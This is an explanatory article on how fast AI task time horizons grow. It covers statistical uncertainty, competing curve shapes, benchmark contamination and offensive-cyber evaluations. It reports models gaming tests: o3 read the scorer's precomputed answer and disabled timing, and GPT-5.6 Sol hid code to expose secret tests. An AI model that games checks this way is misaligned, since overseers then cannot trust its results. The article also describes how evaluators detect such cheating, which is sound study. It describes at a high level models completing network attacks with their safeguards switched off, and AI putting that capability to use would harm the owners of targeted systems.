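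The leave-one-out range is so much narrower because the fits share most of their data. Any two fits have four of their five models in common, so they are bound to agree fairly well. A new set of six models could differ from the original in every data point. Leaving out models also can't reveal an error that affects them all, such as one caused by an unrepresentative set of long tasks.

AISI's real models may lie much closer to their trend line than the invented ones do, and if so, its true interval is narrower. AISI could show this by publishing the growth rate it gets when it leaves out each model in turn. The jackknife method turns those rates into a standard error. In the invented example, it gives 0.034 doublings per month, close to the formula's 0.040.

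### One past, three futures

All these intervals assume that the horizon grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. The main alternatives are faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and a sigmoid, or S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling.

With only a short record, the shapes can be almost impossible to tell apart. The three curves below have the same horizon today. The exponential doubles every 4.7 months. On the accelerating curve, the next doubling also takes 4.7 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The S-curve has the same underlying growth rate as the exponential and has reached a tenth of its ceiling.

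| Shape | Doublings in the past 14 months | Growth in the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than exponential | 2.5 | 110-fold |
| Exponential | 3.0 | 34-fold |
| Levelling off | 2.9 | 8-fold |

The curves differ by at most half a doubling in the past, which is no more than the scatter of a single model in the six-model example, but they differ by a factor of 14 two years from now. On the accelerating curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 47 months because the ever shorter doubling times add up to a finite total.

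Kwa and colleagues chose the exponential because it fits METR's data well (R² of at least 0.96) with only two adjustable numbers. A straight line in minutes fits poorly, and so does a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. They also considered more flexible curves, but with 12 frontier models they expected these to fit the noise instead of improving the forecast. They argue against the S-curve because its early part looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings, and because METR has seen no sign of a slowdown.

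These are good reasons to summarize past progress with an exponential, but weaker reasons to extrapolate from it, because the true curve may be one that the data cannot identify.

### The case that growth is levelling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that there were signs of a slowdown. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 frontier models, the newest from November 2025, and found that its inflection point, where growth in minutes per month starts to fall, was 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so its typical error was about five minutes rather than 18.

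This comparison favours the sigmoid because it has an extra parameter and because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors on a logarithmic scale. When errors are measured in minutes, only the last few models noticeably affect the fit. For example, an exponential that puts GPT-2 at 20 seconds instead of two barely increases the total error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

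Their sigmoid also makes predictions that can be checked against later models. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is around June 2025. METR's horizons for models from that time were about two hours, so the ceiling must be about four. Eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, since corrected to 12 hours. METR's newer suite gives longer horizons, with GPT-5's up by 55%, but that explains only part of the gap. The 40 hours that Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra in September is far above the ceiling. A sigmoid's growth rate also halves by the inflection point, whereas METR's horizons grew faster in 2025 than before.

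Ge and colleagues' second model treats the horizon as the product of two factors, the abilities of the base model and those added by training it to reason, each following its own sigmoid. They prove that a product of several staggered sigmoids keeps growing rapidly until the last one flattens, because each new technology drives growth as the previous one levels off. On this view, the long exponential comes from a series of breakthroughs and ends when they stop. Their fit gives inflection points of November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

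The evidence for these dates is thin. A version of the model with exponentials in place of sigmoids had a mean squared error of 2,875, far worse than METR's simple exponential, despite being more flexible. This can only happen because Ge and colleagues fitted it to a different target, success rates on individual tasks, so the errors in minutes are a poor basis for choosing between curve shapes. There is also no visible slowdown since June. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, still found some capabilities improving exponentially. However, a few months are too short to rule out a gradual flattening, and Ge and colleagues did not offer their dates as a rigorous forecast. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and argue that data alone cannot rule out either possibility.

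### Moss's four curves

Jonas Moss made the fairest comparison of the shapes, since he fitted them all the same way. He used item-response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian later did, and modeled AI ability over time with four curves: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic, which accelerates; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and an S-curve.

All four fitted equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about six points, and their predicted success rates were almost equally accurate. Their forecasts were very different:

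| Curve for ability | 50% horizon reaches one month (95% range) | 50% horizon reaches 125 years (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
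| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give central dates for a one-month horizon that are ten months apart. For a horizon of 125 years, which Moss connects with forecasts of fully automated programming, the gap is more than two and a half years. The straight line's range for 125 years is 28 months wide and does not include the quadratic's central forecast. Moss concludes that forecasters have to use their prior beliefs to choose between the curves.

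The data gave some evidence about the shape of the trend. When Moss fitted a power law that could either speed up or slow down, the fit favoured speeding up. The S-curve fitted equally well only because it could put the slowdown in the future. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, but the data barely changed the date he had assumed beforehand.

Kwa objected that Moss had used only METR's newer data, and guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019. When Moss repeated the analysis with all the models, the scores were even closer together, within about three points, so the longer record didn't settle which curve fits best. Every smooth curve fit the bend around 2024 poorly.

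Moss warns that all his ranges are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact and had no access to the individual timings. ErnestScribbler's later result suggests that this affects the horizons more than the doubling time.

Moss's other claim, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, held up less well. He argued that METR calculates success on a task of average difficulty for its length, whereas a user faces a random task, which may be much harder. Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curve already includes tasks of all difficulties, and Moss withdrew his description of METR's method. They still disagreed about the numbers. For a model that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's analysis gave five minutes for a random task and 110 minutes for one of average difficulty. Barry used a Bayesian model to estimate 80% horizons for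 recent AI models and got results about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's were so short because Moss had mixed tasks that people had timed with tasks whose times were only estimates.

Moss thought the choice between average and random tasks would move forecasts by at most about a year. But in his results, the date for a one-month horizon at 80% reliability moves by 11 months with the quadratic and 20 months with the straight line. That is still small compared with the effect on the horizon, because the choice shifts the trend down without changing its slope.

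### What no error bar covers

An interval may include only a little of the uncertainty about a future value, as Kwa and colleagues' first forecast shows. They extended the trend since 2019 to a horizon of one working month and got an 80% interval about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. To get it, they varied the tasks, the attempts, the models, the human times and several details of the fit. But they left out whether the trend would change and whether results on their tasks carry over to real work, which they wrote were the sources of most of their uncertainty. Using only models from 2024 and 2025 moved about half of the probability to 2027 or earlier.

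Kwa also thinks the time horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. An AI that could do everything human experts can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. It is unclear when the curve will start to bend upward. He notes that the AI Futures timelines model, a forecast of when AI will automate programming, has a parameter for how quickly successive doublings get easier. Changing it can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and Kwa says there is little data to set it.

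## Can contamination or changed test conditions look like progress?

All these intervals take the test results at face value. But a model may have seen the answers during training, practised on very similar tasks or tricked the scoring program, and newer models may have had more tokens or better tools than older ones. As with errors in the human times, this changes the doubling time only if the effect grows or shrinks from model to model. In doublings per month,

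measured growth rate = true growth rate + growth rate of the distortion

Suppose an unfair advantage inflates measured time horizons by a factor that grows steadily over a 16-month window, from 1 for the oldest model to 1.5 for the newest. This adds 0.58 of a doubling over the window, or 0.037 per month, so a true doubling time of 5.7 months looks like 4.7. A growing handicap of the same size would make a true doubling time of 4.7 months look like 5.7.

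### Answers in the training data

Once somebody publishes a benchmark task and its solution, copies and discussions spread across the web, and some end up in the training data of later models unless developers filter them out. Models trained before publication can't have seen the task, so contamination tends to favour newer models and make the doubling time look too short, at least until every model being compared has seen the same tasks.

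The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs that Kwa and colleagues used for comparison. Its 500 tasks are real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, and the programmers' original fixes are public. A model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its repair passes hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

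One reason is that many of the hidden tests reject correct repairs. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests require a particular function name that the task description never mentions, and others check for fixes to bugs it leaves out. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are therefore faulty. A model that knew nothing about the original fixes would have trouble scoring above 84%, and the best score had reached 80.9%.

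The other reason is that models can reproduce some of the original fixes. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns, while a judge model rated how much they revealed. All three could reproduce an original fix or the exact wording of a task. Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of both when given only a task's ID.

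OpenAI concludes that rising scores on this benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. This is convincing for scores above 80%, where many of the remaining tasks are nearly impossible without inside knowledge. The conclusion is less certain for lower scores, because a model that can recall a fix when prompted might have solved the task without recalling it, and OpenAI does not estimate how many points contamination added. Contamination may also have contributed to the 70-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated from this benchmark.

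Most of METR's tasks are private. Of the 228 tasks in the current suite, 34 have public descriptions and solutions. These are one single-step task, 28 tasks from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. Witkin objects that about 34% of the full HCAST collection has public solutions, which he thinks are almost certainly in the training data. The share is 18% in the part of HCAST that METR now uses.

METR checked whether this matters by recalculating the horizons from private tasks alone. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR attributes the gap to the four research-engineering tasks mentioned earlier, on which Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time and Claude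 Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. In these tasks, a model has to improve a measured result as far as it can, and Claude Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at such optimisation outside METR's suite.

METR's explanation is more plausible than contamination. Claude Opus 4.5 came out two and a half months before Claude Opus 4.6, so any public tasks in Opus 4.6's training data were probably in Opus 4.5's too. But the four tasks still affect the trend. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 a year later, the horizon doubled every 3.2 months on the full suite. If we use the private-task figure for Opus 4.6 and keep the same figure for 3.7 Sonnet, it doubled every 4.0 months.

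The 80% horizons are more sensitive to removing the public tasks, and many recent models do somewhat worse without them. Contamination would explain this, but so would recent models being good at RE-Bench, because all of its tasks are public and so are removed too. AISI's 4.2-month estimate for software uses METR's 80% horizons, so the estimate would be worth recalculating from the private tasks.

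Results on private hacking tasks also suggest that contamination is not the main cause of recent progress. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from the security firm Irregular, describes exercises that the firm keeps secret and designs not to overlap with public ones. The best models almost never solved the hard exercises until mid-2025, but by late autumn they solved roughly 60%. Memorised answers probably don't explain this jump, though Irregular had also changed its scaffolds, which may have contributed.

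On the public benchmark CyBench, the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Some older models' scores in that series were lowered to correct for contamination. The corrections are sensible, but they make progress look faster than it was if newer models' scores also need correcting and haven't been corrected.

### Practising for the test

Developers can prepare a model for a test without seeing the questions. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from late 2025, points out that the frontier horizon was between one and four hours that year, a range in which METR's suite had only 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks are public, and most are hacking contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could therefore write or buy similar problems, train on them and get a longer horizon. The author doesn't accuse anyone of doing this to improve their METR results.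 Developers have commercial reasons to train these skills, and OpenAI has said that it does so for its Codex models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's estimated horizon. It solved about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours but none of the six between two and four hours, most of which were hacking contests. METR's curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. The author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking for safety reasons. If so, its horizon was shorter than its general ability would suggest, and relaxing that policy later would look like rapid progress.

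The effect could be large for a short trend. According to one commenter, GPT-5 scored 70% on METR's tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%, with about twice GPT-5's horizon. If all 170 tasks in the old suite counted equally, those five points would be eight or nine tasks, so each additional task solved would add about an eighth of a doubling. Going from solving none of the 14 tasks to solving all of them would add about 1.8 doublings. That is a modest share of the growth since 2019 but most of the 2.4 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on the old suite. The real effect must be smaller, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already solved some of the 14.

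The post's author also claims that METR's logistic curve produces a steady exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that other curves give an exponential too. He attributes the trend to task lengths that are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and to scores that rise at a steady rate. Another reader estimated each horizon using only tasks of similar length and got wider intervals but a similar trend. The post's author accepted that the curve probably doesn't matter, but still considers the choice of topics a serious problem. A co-author of METR's original paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks is among the main reasons people misinterpret time horizons.

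METR has since added 73 tasks, which makes the trend less dependent on those 14, but all the new tasks come from HCAST, so the range of topics is not much wider. Whether targeted training distorts the trend depends on the claim being made. A model trained heavily on hacking is better at hacking, and a government worried about cyberattacks should count that as progress. But if developers concentrate on the skills in the suite, the measured doubling time will be too short for the kinds of work they neglect.

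### Passing without solving the task

Some models cheat on tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. METR's scoring program calculated the correct answer in advance to compare with the output. o3's program found this answer in memory and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a function needed to time the program properly. When METR asked o3 whether its plan was what the user intended, it answered no ten times out of ten. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference.

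METR found o3 cheating in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench. Models can read the entire scoring program there, which may partly explain the difference, but RE-Bench tasks are also harder and use different scaffolds. METR excludes successful cheats from its results, so only the cheats it misses can make its time-horizon estimates too long.

To find cases of cheating, METR inspected unusually high scores and had another model read the runs, then reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. It compared the two methods on runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found the same two cases, the search for high scores found one more, and the model found another two. If the methods miss cases independently, the standard estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found. With so few cases this is only a guess, and it is probably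 too low, because subtle cheating would escape both methods. METR says its count may be a significant underestimate.

Detection of cheating has since become more systematic. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares three ways of catching programming agents that cheat: tests hidden from the agent, a check for edited test files, and a language model acting as a judge. The judge recognised clear cases very well, and hidden tests added little. METR now flags runs using language models and keyword searches, and several people review the flagged runs. In January 2026 it also rewrote or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes simpler precautions for that benchmark: blocking internet access and deleting the part of each project's version history that contains the human fix.

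Screening has its own problems when a model cheats often. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. Its horizon depends mostly on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
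|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The first and last rows differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI, it thinks the model is not far beyond its strongest rivals, so 270 hours is hard to believe.

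Cheating can bias the doubling time in either direction, depending on how much of it METR detects. If newer models cheat more and METR misses a fixed share of it, their horizons become increasingly inflated and the doubling time looks too short. But METR's standard method gives a model no credit when it is caught cheating, even on a task it could have solved honestly, so more detected cheating can make newer models look weaker and the doubling time look too long. It is unclear which effect is larger. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often models cheat.

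### New tools for new models

Better scaffolds can raise scores without any change in the model. This makes progress look faster than it is if evaluators test new models with better scaffolds and keep the old results for older ones. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environment and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Epoch re-ran the most important models and now leaves the old results out of its main chart. Re-running models is the right remedy, but evaluators can't re-run those that companies have withdrawn.

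The choice of scaffold seems to have a fairly small effect on METR's horizons. METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their models. One of METR's scaffolds simply lets the model act, look at the result and act again. Even so, Claude Opus 4.5 did not have a longer horizon with Claude Code, nor did GPT-5 with Codex.

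METR also ran five models on the same tasks with both its old testing software and the version it adopted in January 2026. With the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell only from 289 minutes to 270. This would shorten the doubling time between those two models from about 3.7 months to 3.3. Some of the difference is noise, and the three models that METR ran with both versions on the enlarged suite each had almost the same horizon with either one. But GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software, so comparing their old results with newer models' results from the new software would make progress look slightly too slow.

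### How many tokens should a model get?

Token budgets can have a much larger effect, at least in hacking. Older models usually got stuck early, so extra tokens rarely helped them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how AISI and Irregular tested models released before and during November 2025 with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condenses a model's earlier work so it can keep going without running out of memory.

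Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the gains continued, but each took more tokens than the last. AISI cautions that the samples were too small for precise success rates, and that METR's results suggest some software tasks may not benefit in the same way. A low token limit may therefore distort trends in hacking more than trends in software.

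AISI's fixed token cap means that a larger token budget can't explain a longer horizon, but the cap doesn't affect all models equally. A cap of 2.5 million tokens makes no difference to an older model that gets stuck after one million, but it may stop a newer model halfway through an attack that it would have finished. The cap therefore makes the newest models' horizons shorter, and the estimated doubling time longer, than they would be without it.

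Raising the token cap only for new models causes a larger error in the other direction. At 4.7 months per doubling, the horizon doubles three times in 14 months. AISI estimates the frontier horizon in summer 2026 at two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, a difference of 2.8 doublings. If the first model in the 14-month period were tested with the smaller budget and the last with the larger one, this difference would be added to the real growth, and the doubling time would appear to be about 2.4 months. Evaluators can avoid this by testing every model at several budgets and fitting a separate trend for each budget.

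AISI did something similar with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Increasing the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, but bigger budgets can't explain the nearly sixfold improvement between the two models, because both had the same budget.

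The Decoder reported that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon in the Lyptus study rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with five times the tokens. This jump is harder to interpret because, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a brief web summary of the study, Lyptus got the higher figure by re-running the tasks that the model had failed. A second try helps even without extra tokens. Suppose that the model has an even chance of passing a third of the tasks near the horizon, as GPT-5 did on METR's suite. Retrying the failures would raise the success rate there from 50% to 58%, which, with a slope of 0.6, would make the horizon about 1.75 times as long. The extra tokens would then account for only about a twofold increase out of the total 3.4-fold. This estimate is rough because its inputs come from other models, but Lyptus could settle the question by re-running the failures with the original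 two million tokens.

Horizon length also doesn't measure how much the successes cost. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On a hard task, this cost is usually high for very small token budgets, because almost no attempt succeeds. It falls as the budget becomes large enough for attempts to finish, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for comparing models, and it can differ between models. If the horizon grows while the cost per success on tasks of a given length stays flat or falls, higher spending is not driving the trend.

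AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Its attempts with the larger limit cost about $10 on average. If costs rise in proportion to the limit, an attempt with the smaller one costs 40 cents, so each success costs an average of $8 with the smaller limit and $33 with the larger one. An attacker with many possible targets might prefer short attempts, but longer ones are worth paying for if short attempts never crack a particular target. Even $33 is less than METR paid its contractors for an hour's work, so a real attacker would have little reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens.

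## Do other measurements show the same speed?

The published time horizons for hacking and software agree fairly well, but they share METR's method, many of the same models and some of the same tasks. Measurements made in other ways are a better test if they overlap less. Overlap makes additional measurements much less informative. By the formula for repeated attempts at one task, ten measurements whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent ones.

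### Months instead of minutes

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index that uses no human times. Epoch AI's indices rest on a curve much like METR's, with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α* · (*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is a model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If *α* is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the models are three units apart. A computer fits *C*, *D* and *α* to all the published scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as a chain of shared benchmarks connects them.

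The units are arbitrary, so it would mean nothing for the index to double. But scores on the index have risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025, which gives another way to express a model's lead:

months ahead of trend = (model's score − trend line's score on its release date) / points gained per month

The points cancel out. Nobody has to know how long any task takes a person, and stretching the whole index tenfold would change nothing.

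Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. AISI had found both models above its own trend but could not determine by how much. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, Mythos Preview's seven-month lead would mean a horizon 2.8 times as long as the trend predicts, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.8 times.

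The index overlaps heavily with the time horizon studies. One of its benchmarks is AISI's set of capture-the-flag exercises. Six others appear, in whole or in part, in the Lyptus study, and Epoch AI used Lyptus's measured scores for two of them. Other scores come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which on some tests count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds.

However, much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from benchmarks that none of the hacking horizons use: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-Bench (Anthropic's set of 405 Ethereum contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025). The index is therefore good additional evidence that Mythos Preview was a jump. It doesn't support the 4.7-month doubling time, because a straight line on an arbitrary scale is compatible with any doubling time. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra has since saturated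 ExploitBench, so the index may also need new benchmarks soon.

### Breaking into a whole network

AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a complete attack. One of them, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that GPT-4o barely started. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported the first completion. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten. No earlier model had completed Cooling Tower, an attack on a simulated industrial control system, but this version did so in three of ten attempts.

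AISI had built a route for attackers into The Last Ones. Its next range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route, so a model has to find weaknesses that the designers did not know about. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the median cost of a success at $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some headlines quoted "five hours", which was the time of the fastest run rather than a typical one.

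The conditions were easier than a real attack in several ways:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
- Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no passwords. In effect, they started as attackers who already had a foothold.

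Other conditions may have made the attack harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in. AISI describes the result as a lower bound.

These results don't give a reliable doubling time. AISI says that Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but that it can't put a number on the difference. GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after Mythos Preview, so if Zero Energy is twice as hard, that suggests a doubling every five months, but if it is eight times as hard, the doubling time is about seven weeks. AISI also hasn't tested Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, so nobody knows whether that model would have failed.

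A range shows when models crossed a threshold, and they can cross it very suddenly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which have to succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the attack 52% of the time. Something like this may have happened between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The older model always failed Zero Energy and the newer one always solved it, but their scores on separate network-attack exercises in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* were close, at 94% and 100%.

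Irregular's results also show that some hacking skills are improving faster than others. Success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100% between the two models, but success at evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. GPT-6 Astra did not break into any fully hardened target. A range without active defenders hardly tests evasion, the skill that improved least.

The think tank RAND found another threshold in its tests of hacking ability. In an earlier study, people given eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 almost never solved its harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Anthropic's models as agents, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. The agents used newer models, but they also no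 longer needed a person to carry out their advice. The comparison therefore shows that much more became possible within about eight months, but it can't show how much of that came from better models.

### Slower trends elsewhere

Some skills improve more slowly. A June 2026 estimate put the doubling time at about a year for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. That is well under half the growth rate AISI found for hacking. The slower growth fits the evidence that reasoning models caused much of the recent acceleration, because this test takes away what sets them apart. For most purposes the faster trend is still more relevant, since people who use these models let them reason. But the slower result means that the fast growth depends on how well models use long written reasoning, as well as on what they can work out in a single step.

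The broadest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which applied the time horizon method to nine existing benchmarks and to Tesla's self-driving software. Its results date from July 2025:

| Domain | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
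| Tesla's self-driving software | – | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | – |

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. The gap in computer use is 40- to 100-fold, but a 50-fold gap is only 5.6 doublings, or a delay of about two years if each doubling takes four months. For driving, a doubling every 20 months means 1.5-fold growth a year, compared with eightfold for a doubling every four months.

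The numbers are rough. For many of the benchmarks, METR had only each model's overall score, so it assumed that success fell with task length as it does in METR's own suite. Kwa produced one set of human times by timing himself on mathematics problems, and another by estimating how long candidates should spend on each question of a three-hour exam. The choice of domains also favours fast progress. Benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and people tend to write benchmarks for skills they expect AI to acquire soon. Self-driving was the only domain with data from outside a benchmark, and progress there was by far the slowest. One domain does not establish a pattern, but it is a reason to doubt that benchmark doubling times apply to work in the physical world.

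METR also found cases where a time horizon makes no sense. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Extending that slight decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mainly because long videos are not much harder than short ones. METR therefore dropped benchmarks on which doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half of the models.

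### The same progress, fast and slow

Ordinary office work appears to fail METR's test. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Experienced workers graded the answers, counting an answer as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models succeeded about 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025.

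Mertens and colleagues describe this progress with the equation

log-odds of success = *α* + *δ* · (release date) + *β* · log₁₀(task length)

They found a *β* of only −0.27, so doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by about 8%. The same analysis of METR's data gave −1.08, a curve four times as steep.

This difference has a strange effect on the doubling time. When a task becomes twice as long, the log-odds fall by 0.30 · |*β*|. Newer models make up for this at a rate of *δ* per month, so

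doubling time = 0.30 · |*β*| / *δ*

Mertens and colleagues get a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than any of the main estimates for software or hacking. But the doubling time depends on *β* as well as on the models' rate of improvement, *δ*. If *β* were −1.08 and *δ* were the same, the doubling time would be almost 11 months. As *β* approaches zero, so does the doubling time, even if the models hardly improve.

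Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report success rates, which rose by eight to ten percentage points a year. They also repeated the analysis with stricter standards for the work:

| Standard | Average success, all models | Failure rate of the best models halves in | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60% | 2.2–2.8 years | 2.7 months |
| As good as an average worker | 50% | 2.3–3.1 years | 2.4 months |
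| Better than an average worker | 27% | 3.2–4.5 years | 1.6 months |

The two measures of speed give different answers about which standard the models are approaching fastest. The doubling time is shortest for the best work, but the failure rate fell most slowly there.

Errors in the human times could flatten the curve, since the workers only reported how long each task would take. But Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR, which is much larger than the errors Barry found in METR's times. A likelier reason is that office tasks are less like a chain of steps in which one mistake ruins the result. The estimated speed could also be too high or too low because the data stop in 2025, the models answered in a single reply of at most 700 words, and GPT-4 selected tasks where it judged that a language model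 would save time. For an employer who wants to know how soon AI could take over such work, the failure rate is still a better guide than the 2.7 months.

### Software flaws and real attacks

If AI has become so much better at hacking, there should be signs of it outside tests. Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws recorded by 21 organisations that had access to Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. It was likely to rise further because flaws take time to appear in public records.

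The number of flaws found depends on how hard people look as well as on how good their tools are:

flaws found = amount of searching × flaws found per search

Companies could get a 262% increase from an unchanged model by searching 3.6 times as much. They did search more that spring, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for such searches. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms.

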